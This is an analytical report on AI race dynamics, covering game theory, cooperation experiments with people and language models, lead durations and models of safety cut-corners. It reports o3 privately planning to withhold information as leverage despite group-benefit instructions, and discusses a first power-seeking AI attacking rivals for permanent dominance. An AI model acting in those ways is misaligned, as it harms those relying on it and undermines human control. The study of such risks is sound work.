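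How accurate such a reader must be depends on what a successful disguise is worth. Suppose that A disguises a program that always defects, and B's reader detects the disguise with probability *r*. A gets 1 if B detects it and 5 if not, or 5 − 4*r* on average. That is less than the 3 A would get from mutual cooperation whenever *r* is above one half, so even a mediocre reader can protect cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But if a successful disguise brings permanent dominance worth 101, A expects 101 − 100*r*, and the reader must detect more than 98 percent of disguises. B must also know that A actually runs the code it shows, since a company could show its rival a harmless model and use a different one.

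Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when each program has only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium can sustain. It also increased the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs multiplied at the expense of less successful ones. Partial openness can therefore help, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with complete transparency, because A can't get more than 1 if B submits a program that always defects.

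Players who can keep any deal must also agree on which deal to make. In program equilibrium, programs can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure alone. Suppose A submits a program that defects unless B accepts an arrangement in which both cooperate half the time, and A defects against a cooperating B the other half. A then averages 4 and B 1.5. B should accept this if the alternative is 1, but B could submit an equally demanding program. If neither program accepts the other's terms, both players get 1, even though each can read the other's code. Simulation also becomes harder with more than two players. In a three-player race, each program may have to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the calculation can grow without limit.

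Timing may be the greatest difficulty. People run the companies and governments that are racing now, and AI systems that can verify each other's promises may appear only near the end of the race. In the earlier example, A doubles its resources every four months and B every six, so A leads by 8 to 1 after three years. If reliable merging became possible then, A would have little reason to accept a merger that gave B's aims equal weight. A and B would also need their owners' permission to merge. If they no longer needed it, the race between people would already be over.

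### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2021), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the link between intelligence and cooperation on 214 people in Heidelberg. The participants first took a reasoning test of 36 picture puzzles. On a later day they played up to 42 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner and a 75 percent chance of continuing after every round. The researchers split 108 of the participants into high-scoring and low-scoring sessions, put the other 106 into mixed sessions, and did not tell anyone how the groups were formed.

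In the high-scoring sessions, almost everyone eventually began each new game by cooperating. Cooperation grew more slowly in the low-scoring sessions and levelled off below 100 percent. Over the first 20 games, the cooperation rate was about 10 percentage points higher in the high-scoring sessions than in the mixed ones, and about 22 points lower in the low-scoring sessions. After that, the high-scoring and mixed sessions no longer differed significantly, but the low-scoring sessions were still about 22 points below the mixed ones.

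The high scorers learned to cooperate faster, but they did not start out more cooperative, since intelligence did not predict what people chose in the first round. Proto and colleagues attribute the difference in learning to mistakes. A player who loses track of what the partner did, or of their own plan, can end a profitable partnership by accident. If such mistakes are common, harsh strategies do better, and in the researchers' model players move towards always defecting. The high scorers seem to have become harsher in this way, since they were less likely to forgive a partner's defection when low scorers were in the group. Mixing high and low scorers still raised average payoffs, although the high scorers lost and only the low scorers gained.

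These results are good evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate under favourable conditions, but the conditions here were very favourable. Mutual cooperation paid 48 points each, mutual defection 25, and defecting against a cooperator 50, so a defector gained only 2 points before the partner could respond. Under the grim trigger condition given earlier, cooperation can last if players give the next round at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8 percent, of the weight of the present one. With a 75 percent chance of another round, they were far above this threshold. The payoffs used for the two AI companies require 50 percent.

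The participants also had dozens of games to learn from, and a bad one typically cost them less than half a euro. A company that loses a race for a decisive strategic advantage can't try again with a new partner. Its situation is closer to that first round, in which intelligence made no measurable difference.

### Do more capable language models cooperate more?

Experiments with language models have produced a different pattern. Some use a *public goods game*, in which each player can keep its tokens or put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all the players. In a group of four, each token contributed brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

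In one version, each agent could choose before every round whether to join a group with a sanctioning institution. Members of this group could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one, which could make cooperation safer. Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20 and joined the sanctioning group up to 99 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini, a *reasoning model* trained to work through a problem at length before answering, was better at reasoning than Llama but contributed only 5.4 tokens and joined 28 percent of the time. One o1-mini agent wrote in its reasoning that free-riding was the best strategy for personal gain.

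Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The models were told to maximise their own points, and they made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas. When they played only once, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

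Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. With *repetition*, the same players have an 80 percent chance of meeting again. With *reputation*, partners change after each round, but a player can see what its new partner did before. With *mediation*, players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules are public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for everyone if all players join, and otherwise defect for those who did. A *contract* makes players pay each other according to what they do.

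The table below shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which high-scoring models became more common and the others died out.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for high scores |
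|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | Nearly 100% |

Competition among the models almost eliminated cooperation when no mechanism protected it, but made it nearly universal under three of the mechanisms. GPT-4o, the most generous model in the unprotected games, was also the worst at using a mediator or a contract. More capable models seem less likely to cooperate unconditionally and better at using rules that reward cooperation.

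A contract changes the two AI companies' problem in the same way. Suppose any company that defects must pay the other 3. A lone defector then gets 5 − 3 = 2, while the company that kept its promise gets 0 + 3 = 3. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1. Cooperation is now better for each company whatever the other does. But in *CoopEval*, software made every payment automatically, and the players could trust it completely. Two states that sign a contract about AI have no such software, so the 80 percent measures how well models use a working institution that has already been built for them.

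Reputation did poorly because the models were often reluctant to start cooperating with a stranger, and they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Information about a partner's earlier partners, which in theory helps players tell a cheat from someone punishing a cheat, made the results slightly worse.

Selfish instructions may explain much of this defection. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) therefore told language models to maximise the whole group's revenue. Ten agents running on the same model each held some pieces of information and needed other pieces to complete their tasks. Sending a piece to another agent took nothing from the sender. The researchers ran the 20-round experiment five times for each of eight models.

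Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79 percent as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group would have, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 percent. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50 percent. General capability barely correlated with performance across the eight models, but eight is too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

To find out whether o3 was failing to understand the task or failing to help, Yadav and colleagues automated different parts of the task. o3 reached 95 percent when software answered every request for information, but only 15 percent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Although o3 had nothing to gain from bargaining, about 39 percent of its private reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. A small bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled its output.

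However, the automated versions may have changed the models' behaviour in other ways. In the ordinary version o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, but when the software made the requests, its group completed only 17 percent of the possible tasks. A model so willing to help seems unlikely to have become uncooperative, so the flood of automatic requests may have confused it or changed how it understood the situation.

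The effect of sophistication also depends on scarcity. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven small agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points, without knowing its capacity. More sophisticated populations overloaded the resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more. When it could serve only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it more than 90 percent of the time, yet agents in the favoured group still won 84 percent of their rounds. Defection can therefore greatly benefit some individuals even when the group fails.

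Johnson's title is broader than this experiment supports. The language models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and "sophisticated" meant that the population contained different models, learned from rewards or formed groups. Johnson modelled the agents in the simplest population as tossing coins weighted to match the capacity, so their average demand was right from the start and they were not more foolish in any useful sense. Johnson also mentions a separate test, more directly relevant to intelligence, in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones.

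### What happens when people and models play an AI race?

General social dilemmas leave out the prize at the end of a race, but Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han included one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, two players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or both players shared it if they were level.

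Unsafe development could also cause the winner a setback, which wiped out both the prize and everything the winner had earned along the way. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The loser faced no such risk and kept its earnings from each round.

To see the incentives, we can use the payoffs per round given earlier to calculate the average payoff of players who make the same choice in every round. Two Safe players each earn 9 over nine rounds and split the prize of 100, for a total of 59 each. An Unsafe player facing a Safe one earns 21.6 and wins the whole prize, for a total of 121.6, but keeps it only if it avoids a setback.

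| Risk of a setback if always Unsafe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is a stag hunt, because the best choice is to do what the rival does. When the risk is 60 percent, a player should choose Safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too, but when it is 90 percent, being 3 percent sure is enough.

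The human players did not follow this arithmetic. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. A separate measure of how much risk each player liked to take did not predict their choices either. A further, unplanned analysis suggested that players were reacting to each other. In a statistical model based on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so.

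Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often. This finding gives the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If it is real, falling slightly behind could lead a side to take a risk it would otherwise avoid.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. They recorded 60 sequences of choices for each model and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

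| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The percentages do not rise or fall with capability in any simple way. GPT-5-nano, a small model, chose Safe most often, while the much larger Claude Opus 5 came third. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33 percent does not show how strongly its choices depended on the risk. This pattern is close to the best strategy under the payoff table for two players that expect each other to reason in the same way.

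Instructions had an even larger effect than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues gave the models a description of an executive's attitude to risk, and the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious. A developer could therefore make the same system cooperate or defect with a sentence or two of instructions. In races between AI agents, the owners' aims may matter more than the agents' intelligence.

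It is also doubtful that all the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent. They did not report the same test for the seven models, most of which are small or fast versions of larger ones. The largest models might do much better, but we can't infer this from their choices alone.

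Players in these experiments can't talk to each other, form alliances or change the rules. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, allows all of this. Teams act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators work out the consequences of their decisions over several simulated years. The facilitators report that races and fragile international agreements recur. These games can reveal possibilities that a simple model leaves out, such as spying or a sudden crisis. But the facilitators help determine whether a gamble succeeds, and they can't easily replay a game with one rule changed to find out what caused the result. The players also know that their losses won't be real.

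### What does equal intelligence settle?

If A and B are equally intelligent, A can't expect B to overlook a better option or fall for a simple trick. In the race with a 60 percent risk, both can work out that mutual restraint is best, and each knows the other can too. But each also knows the other will press ahead if it is less than 68 percent sure that its rival will hold back. Making both players more intelligent does not by itself raise this confidence. They need a reason to believe each other, such as access to each other's code, a contract that someone will enforce, or a long history of dealing with each other.

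At a risk of 10 percent, equally intelligent players would both press ahead, which is the rational choice given that game's payoffs. Greater intelligence could still help by correcting mistakes about the danger, for example if it led the players to discover that the true risk was 60 percent. But it can't remove a conflict that remains when everyone agrees on the facts.

Equal players may not stay equal, either. Unlike players in most contests, AI developers are competing to build more intelligent systems. If A breaks an agreement with B by moving chips from safety work to training, it may soon have a more capable system than B does, and that system can help A plan its next move. By the time B discovers the breach, it may no longer be A's equal.

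## Is the AI race winner-take-all?

Once A has broken its agreement with B and built the more capable system, its gain depends on how long it stays ahead. If B catches up within a few months, A has won some customers and lost B's trust. If B can never catch up, A may end up with nearly everything.

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's demanding 2014 definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The advantage must also last long enough for its holder to use it. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

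A small lead can become permanent if it grows faster than rivals can close it, or if the leader uses it to stop them from catching up.

### AI that improves AI

If AI systems do AI research, the company with the best system can build its next one sooner. Suppose an improvement speeds up the company's research enough to produce a second improvement *k* times as large, which in turn produces a third *k*² times as large as the first, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first one. A head start worth one month of progress then levels off at two months' worth when *k* is 0.5, and at five months' worth when *k* is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, the head start grows without limit, at least until something outside this simple model stops it. Two people can therefore agree that AI speeds up research a great deal and still disagree about whether the race is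 winner-take-all.

The work that AI can't do limits *k*. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do half of the work ten times as fast. The project then takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, which is less than twice as fast. If AI can do 90 percent of the work, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, and people spend more than half of that time on the remaining tenth of the work. Experiments also need chips, and generating more ideas for experiments doesn't provide more chips to run them on.

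### Money and chips

A better model brings in revenue, which can buy the chips for the next model. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Demand for AI output also appeared to be growing much faster than supply. When chips are scarce, a company that already has them can keep selling while a latecomer waits for delivery.

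A single purchase of chips, however, soon loses its importance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, a company that owns 10 percent of it today and buys nothing more will own 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. To stay ahead, A must keep outspending rivals who can also raise money from investors.

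The gap between countries is larger than the gap between companies. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the US and about 10 percent to China. But several competing American companies share that 72 percent, so none of them has as large a lead as the country does.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. It could not under ordinary exponential growth, because the leader's economy stays the same multiple of the others' when all grow at the same rate.

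AI might change this by turning output into labour. A country could use its income to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more income, so its growth rate would rise with its size. Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *cY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *c* is the same for everyone. Suppose a leader begins with 60 percent of world output and an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year, and the rest of the world begins with 40 percent.

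| Time | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 years | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 years | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 years | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output after ten years, so it can only describe part of the process. But it shows how a moderate lead could become overwhelming even while everyone else keeps growing.

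If countries trade, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. Trading countries grow more like a single economy, so if the US had 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the US could pass half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable change would take the US to about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already have more than half.

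But no country makes everything it needs. If the US stopped trading, it would have to rebuild parts of the chip industry that now exist only abroad. Forethought argues that a country might accept this if its economy was about to double every year or faster, because the loss would not last long. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

Members of a winning bloc would have reason to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal players can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Players who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms. Forethought doubts that this foresight would protect the excluded players, since a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

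A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might take 90 percent of the energy available in the solar system, and other countries could then never catch up by copying its technology. It is less clear that a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly all of the energy, because the others would know what was at stake.

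A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machines doubled in number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected a doubling time of about a year after AGI and thought the company would probably not overtake the rest of the world. It later judged this more plausible because the company might first use AI to improve its software very rapidly.

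### Is a gradual takeoff enough?

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A sudden takeoff would favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Some people argue that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage, even though it seems to give rivals time to catch up.

They argue that a lead of fixed length becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If the world makes ten years' worth of technical progress in one year, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years at the old pace. The leader can also keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. A large coalition of followers would have trouble keeping its discoveries from the leader because so many people would know them.

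The main objection is that hoarding costs money. Companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund the next inventions, so a company that sold nothing would fall behind those that traded. It also could not own more chips than everyone else combined unless it already accounted for a large part of the world's spending. The reply is that the leader does not have to hoard forever. Investors or a rich parent company could support it for a few years, and a government could do so for longer.

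Both sides of this dispute think a state is more likely than a private company to gain a decisive advantage. Their disagreement about companies is over whether progress comes mainly from a few people's ideas, which are easy to hoard, or from chips and energy, which a company has to keep buying.

### Attack and defence

A leader that can't outgrow its rivals might disable them. In a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the first power-seeking AI will attack potential rivals as soon as it can, and that the second will prepare a defence. The first one wins permanently if

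attack time < development lag + defence time.

The development lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the first AI almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3 percent. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result because both AIs have to go through it. In this model, a slow takeoff therefore reduces the first AI's chance of winning only if it also shortens the lag or makes attacks slower.

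Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences. If each has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner has only a 10 percent chance of being humanity's ally. If there are many, about one in ten would be on humanity's side, and these could form coalitions. They acknowledge that constant fighting among the others could kill people.

The model's harshest assumption is that an attack permanently disables anyone who has no defence ready. Such an attack may not exist. In cybersecurity, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The advantage may shift to the defender when it has the resources to find nearly all of its flaws.

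Both effects appeared in late 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offered the model only to approved security customers. This restriction gives defenders a chance to repair the flaws first. But repairs take time to reach users. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which another model, GLM 5.3, used published repairs to break into six versions of Firefox that did not have them yet, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The defence time in the inequality therefore includes the wait for everyone to update.

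GLM 5.3 is an *open-weight* model, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make it work and anyone can run it. The leader was therefore not the only one with this ability.

### How do rivals catch up?

Forethought thinks the best objection to its own argument is that followers can copy the leader. Once the leader has discovered what works, a follower often only has to learn that it works. In the 20th century, Japan and China grew faster than the US partly by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training methods. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how the model's performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question.

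Selling a model also lets rivals train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers can steal what a company does not sell. An engineer who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, so the new employer ends up better informed even under a strict ban on taking documents. And competing developers depend on many of the same chip manufacturers, whose improvements reach all of their customers.

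A leader could block some of these routes, but Forethought thinks doing so would take a large and well-coordinated effort. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If a German factory used an American system to learn how to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but that would make the country poorer in the short run and risk losing customers to China.

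Theft might become harder once AI systems do most of the research. Fewer people would know the important secrets, and if the AI systems obey the company, it can control them more closely than its employees. A leader would benefit most after automating its research, so a rival that wants to copy its work would need to do so before then.

### How long have leads lasted?

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Seventeen models took first place on the index between GPT-4's release and June 2026, and the median lead was about seven weeks. These were the longest:

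| Model | Developer | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

These figures somewhat understate how long leads lasted. A model's lead ends even when its own developer replaces it. For example, o1 directly followed o1-mini, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Some changes at the top were also within the margin of error, and several leads would be moderately longer if Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes.

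First place continued to change hands after June. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first in October, and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on a separate index. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

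It also matters what the leader is ahead in. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported rankings from Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. In the last full week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall and Fable 5.2 came eighth. On this kind of scale, the 25-point gap between them means people would prefer Carbon's answer about 54 percent of the time. In a separate ranking for building websites, Fable 5.2 came first and Carbon fourth. Similarly, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software engineering, 164 to 167. A lead in software may help a developer more than a lead in popularity because AI research consists largely of writing software.

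The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models shows how long a capability stays out of everyone else's reach. Epoch AI found that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure treats an open model as having caught up if the data can't rule out that it is equally good. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Mantell and Stewart put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

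The true gaps may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. All these measurements compare released models, so they reveal little about a hidden lead.

A seven-week lead may still be dangerous. If it equals the development lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, and a defence takes 20 days, any decisive attack that the leader can prepare in less than 69 days will succeed. A lead this short is reassuring only if such an attack is impossible or takes at least 69 days to prepare.

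### Is the research loop already sustaining itself?

The Epoch index grew faster after late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, and Fable 5.2 scored above even this faster trend. A self-sustaining research loop could explain that score, but so could more chips or a single good idea. Bogaart and colleagues mention the debate about AI's contribution to AI research and call the score "just one data point". Several more releases, each further above the old trend than the last, would be better evidence of such a loop.

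Tests of real work suggest that people still do much that AI can't replace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. But an earlier round of these tests included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, which differ from training a new AI model. A system can also speed up a researcher's work without being good enough to do it alone. These results are therefore evidence against full automation of research, but we can't infer the value of *k* from them.

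Even a strong loop would make the race winner-take-all only if it gave the leader something its rivals lacked. If A and B have equally good AI researchers, both move faster and neither pulls away. The frequent changes in first place suggest that, up to November 2026, no company had kept such an advantage for long. A company could still gain one later, for example by keeping its best research system for its own use.

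### What if players only believe in a decisive prize?

A company has to decide whether to defect before it knows if its lead will last, so its temptation to defect depends on how large it believes the prize is. If that belief is wrong, defecting may bring a different result than the company expected.

Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 3 a year and mutual defection 1, as before. A believes that defecting gives it a 20 percent chance of permanent dominance worth 21 a year, with mutual defection otherwise. It expects 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 a year from defecting, which is more than 3, so it defects. If rivals can in fact always catch up, A has no chance of dominance and gets 1 a year, which is 2 less than it would get from mutual cooperation. B loses the same amount, even though it made no mistake.

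When the prize is imaginary, published measurements of how quickly rivals catch up might persuade A that it has nothing to win. But A also has to consider what B believes. In the stag hunt, A should press ahead if it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that B will hold back, even if A knows that the prize is an illusion. The measurements help most if A and B both accept them and each knows that the other does.

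If the race really is winner-take-all, better information can make cooperation less likely, because a player who doubted the prize learns that defecting pays. Cooperation then requires changing the players' incentives. Rivals could detect a breach early enough to prevent an outright win, or agree in advance to share the winner's gains.

The record of short leads makes a decisive prize less likely but can't rule it out. Seventeen leads on the Epoch index had ended by June 2026. If each lead had an independent 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, the chance that all seventeen would end would still be 17 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance, it would be 71 percent. Under the condition for an outright win given earlier, a 2 percent chance is about enough to tempt a player who values dominance at 101 a year to defect, even if that player accepts every measurement. The conditions may also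 change, since past leads are weak evidence about a future in which *k* is greater than 1.

The belief that the race is winner-take-all can also help make it so. Forethought concludes that a leader would have to work hard to stop its technology from spreading. A government that expects a decisive advantage has a reason to do that work. It may restrict exports and keep its companies' research secret, which makes leads last longer. A government that expects rivals to catch up has less reason to give up export sales, which help those rivals catch up.

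## Why would a developer cut safety to win?

A developer that expects a large prize for winning must still decide how much safety to give up for it. Halving its testing time makes it more likely to finish first, but also makes a disaster more likely if it does. Researchers have used several formal models to calculate how much safety a developer would give up when its rivals face the same choice.

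### How much safety does the winner keep?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7 and loses to a less capable team with capability 1 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8.

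The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. In the example, the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of working as intended and an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers it as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be purely commercial, since it measures everything a team loses by coming second.

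When two teams have enmity 1 and a maximum capability of 2, how much safety they keep at the Nash equilibrium depends on what they know.

Suppose neither team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to this position in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If both teams plan for complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.1 raises that chance by 5 percentage points, but it also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. That loss of 0.05 cancels the gain, so both teams keep complete safety and no disaster occurs. In general, the equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

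If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team has more reason to cut safety, because it would probably lose otherwise. In this example, the equilibrium safety level is half the team's capability, so a team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. The more capable team still wins, but when both are weak, even the winner has cut safety heavily. The average risk of disaster is 33 percent.

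If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could overtake it with a level just under 0.5, and would have nearly an even chance of success instead of certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its level to 0.3, where the follower can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but now with a 70 percent chance of disaster. The leader's safety level is always the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 42 percent.

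The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

### When do more rivals, enmity and information raise the risk?

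With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, cutting safety by 0.1 still raises a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But the team would have won only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.02. If enmity is 1, each team cuts its safety level to 0.4, where the gain and the loss balance. When everyone's capability is public, extra teams are dangerous for another reason, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability.

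Extra teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. The higher maximum matters because it makes capability count more relative to risk-taking. If the maximum were close to 0, the race would be decided by precautions, and in equilibrium no team would take any.

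Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.6, because the follower now has something to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims. But teams that share discoveries also learn how capable their rivals are, and in the table this knowledge increases the risk.

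Knowing a rival's capability can also lower the risk. With two teams, enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 42 percent if all capabilities are public and 56 percent if each team knows only its own. A weak team has less need to cut safety if it can see that its rival is even weaker.

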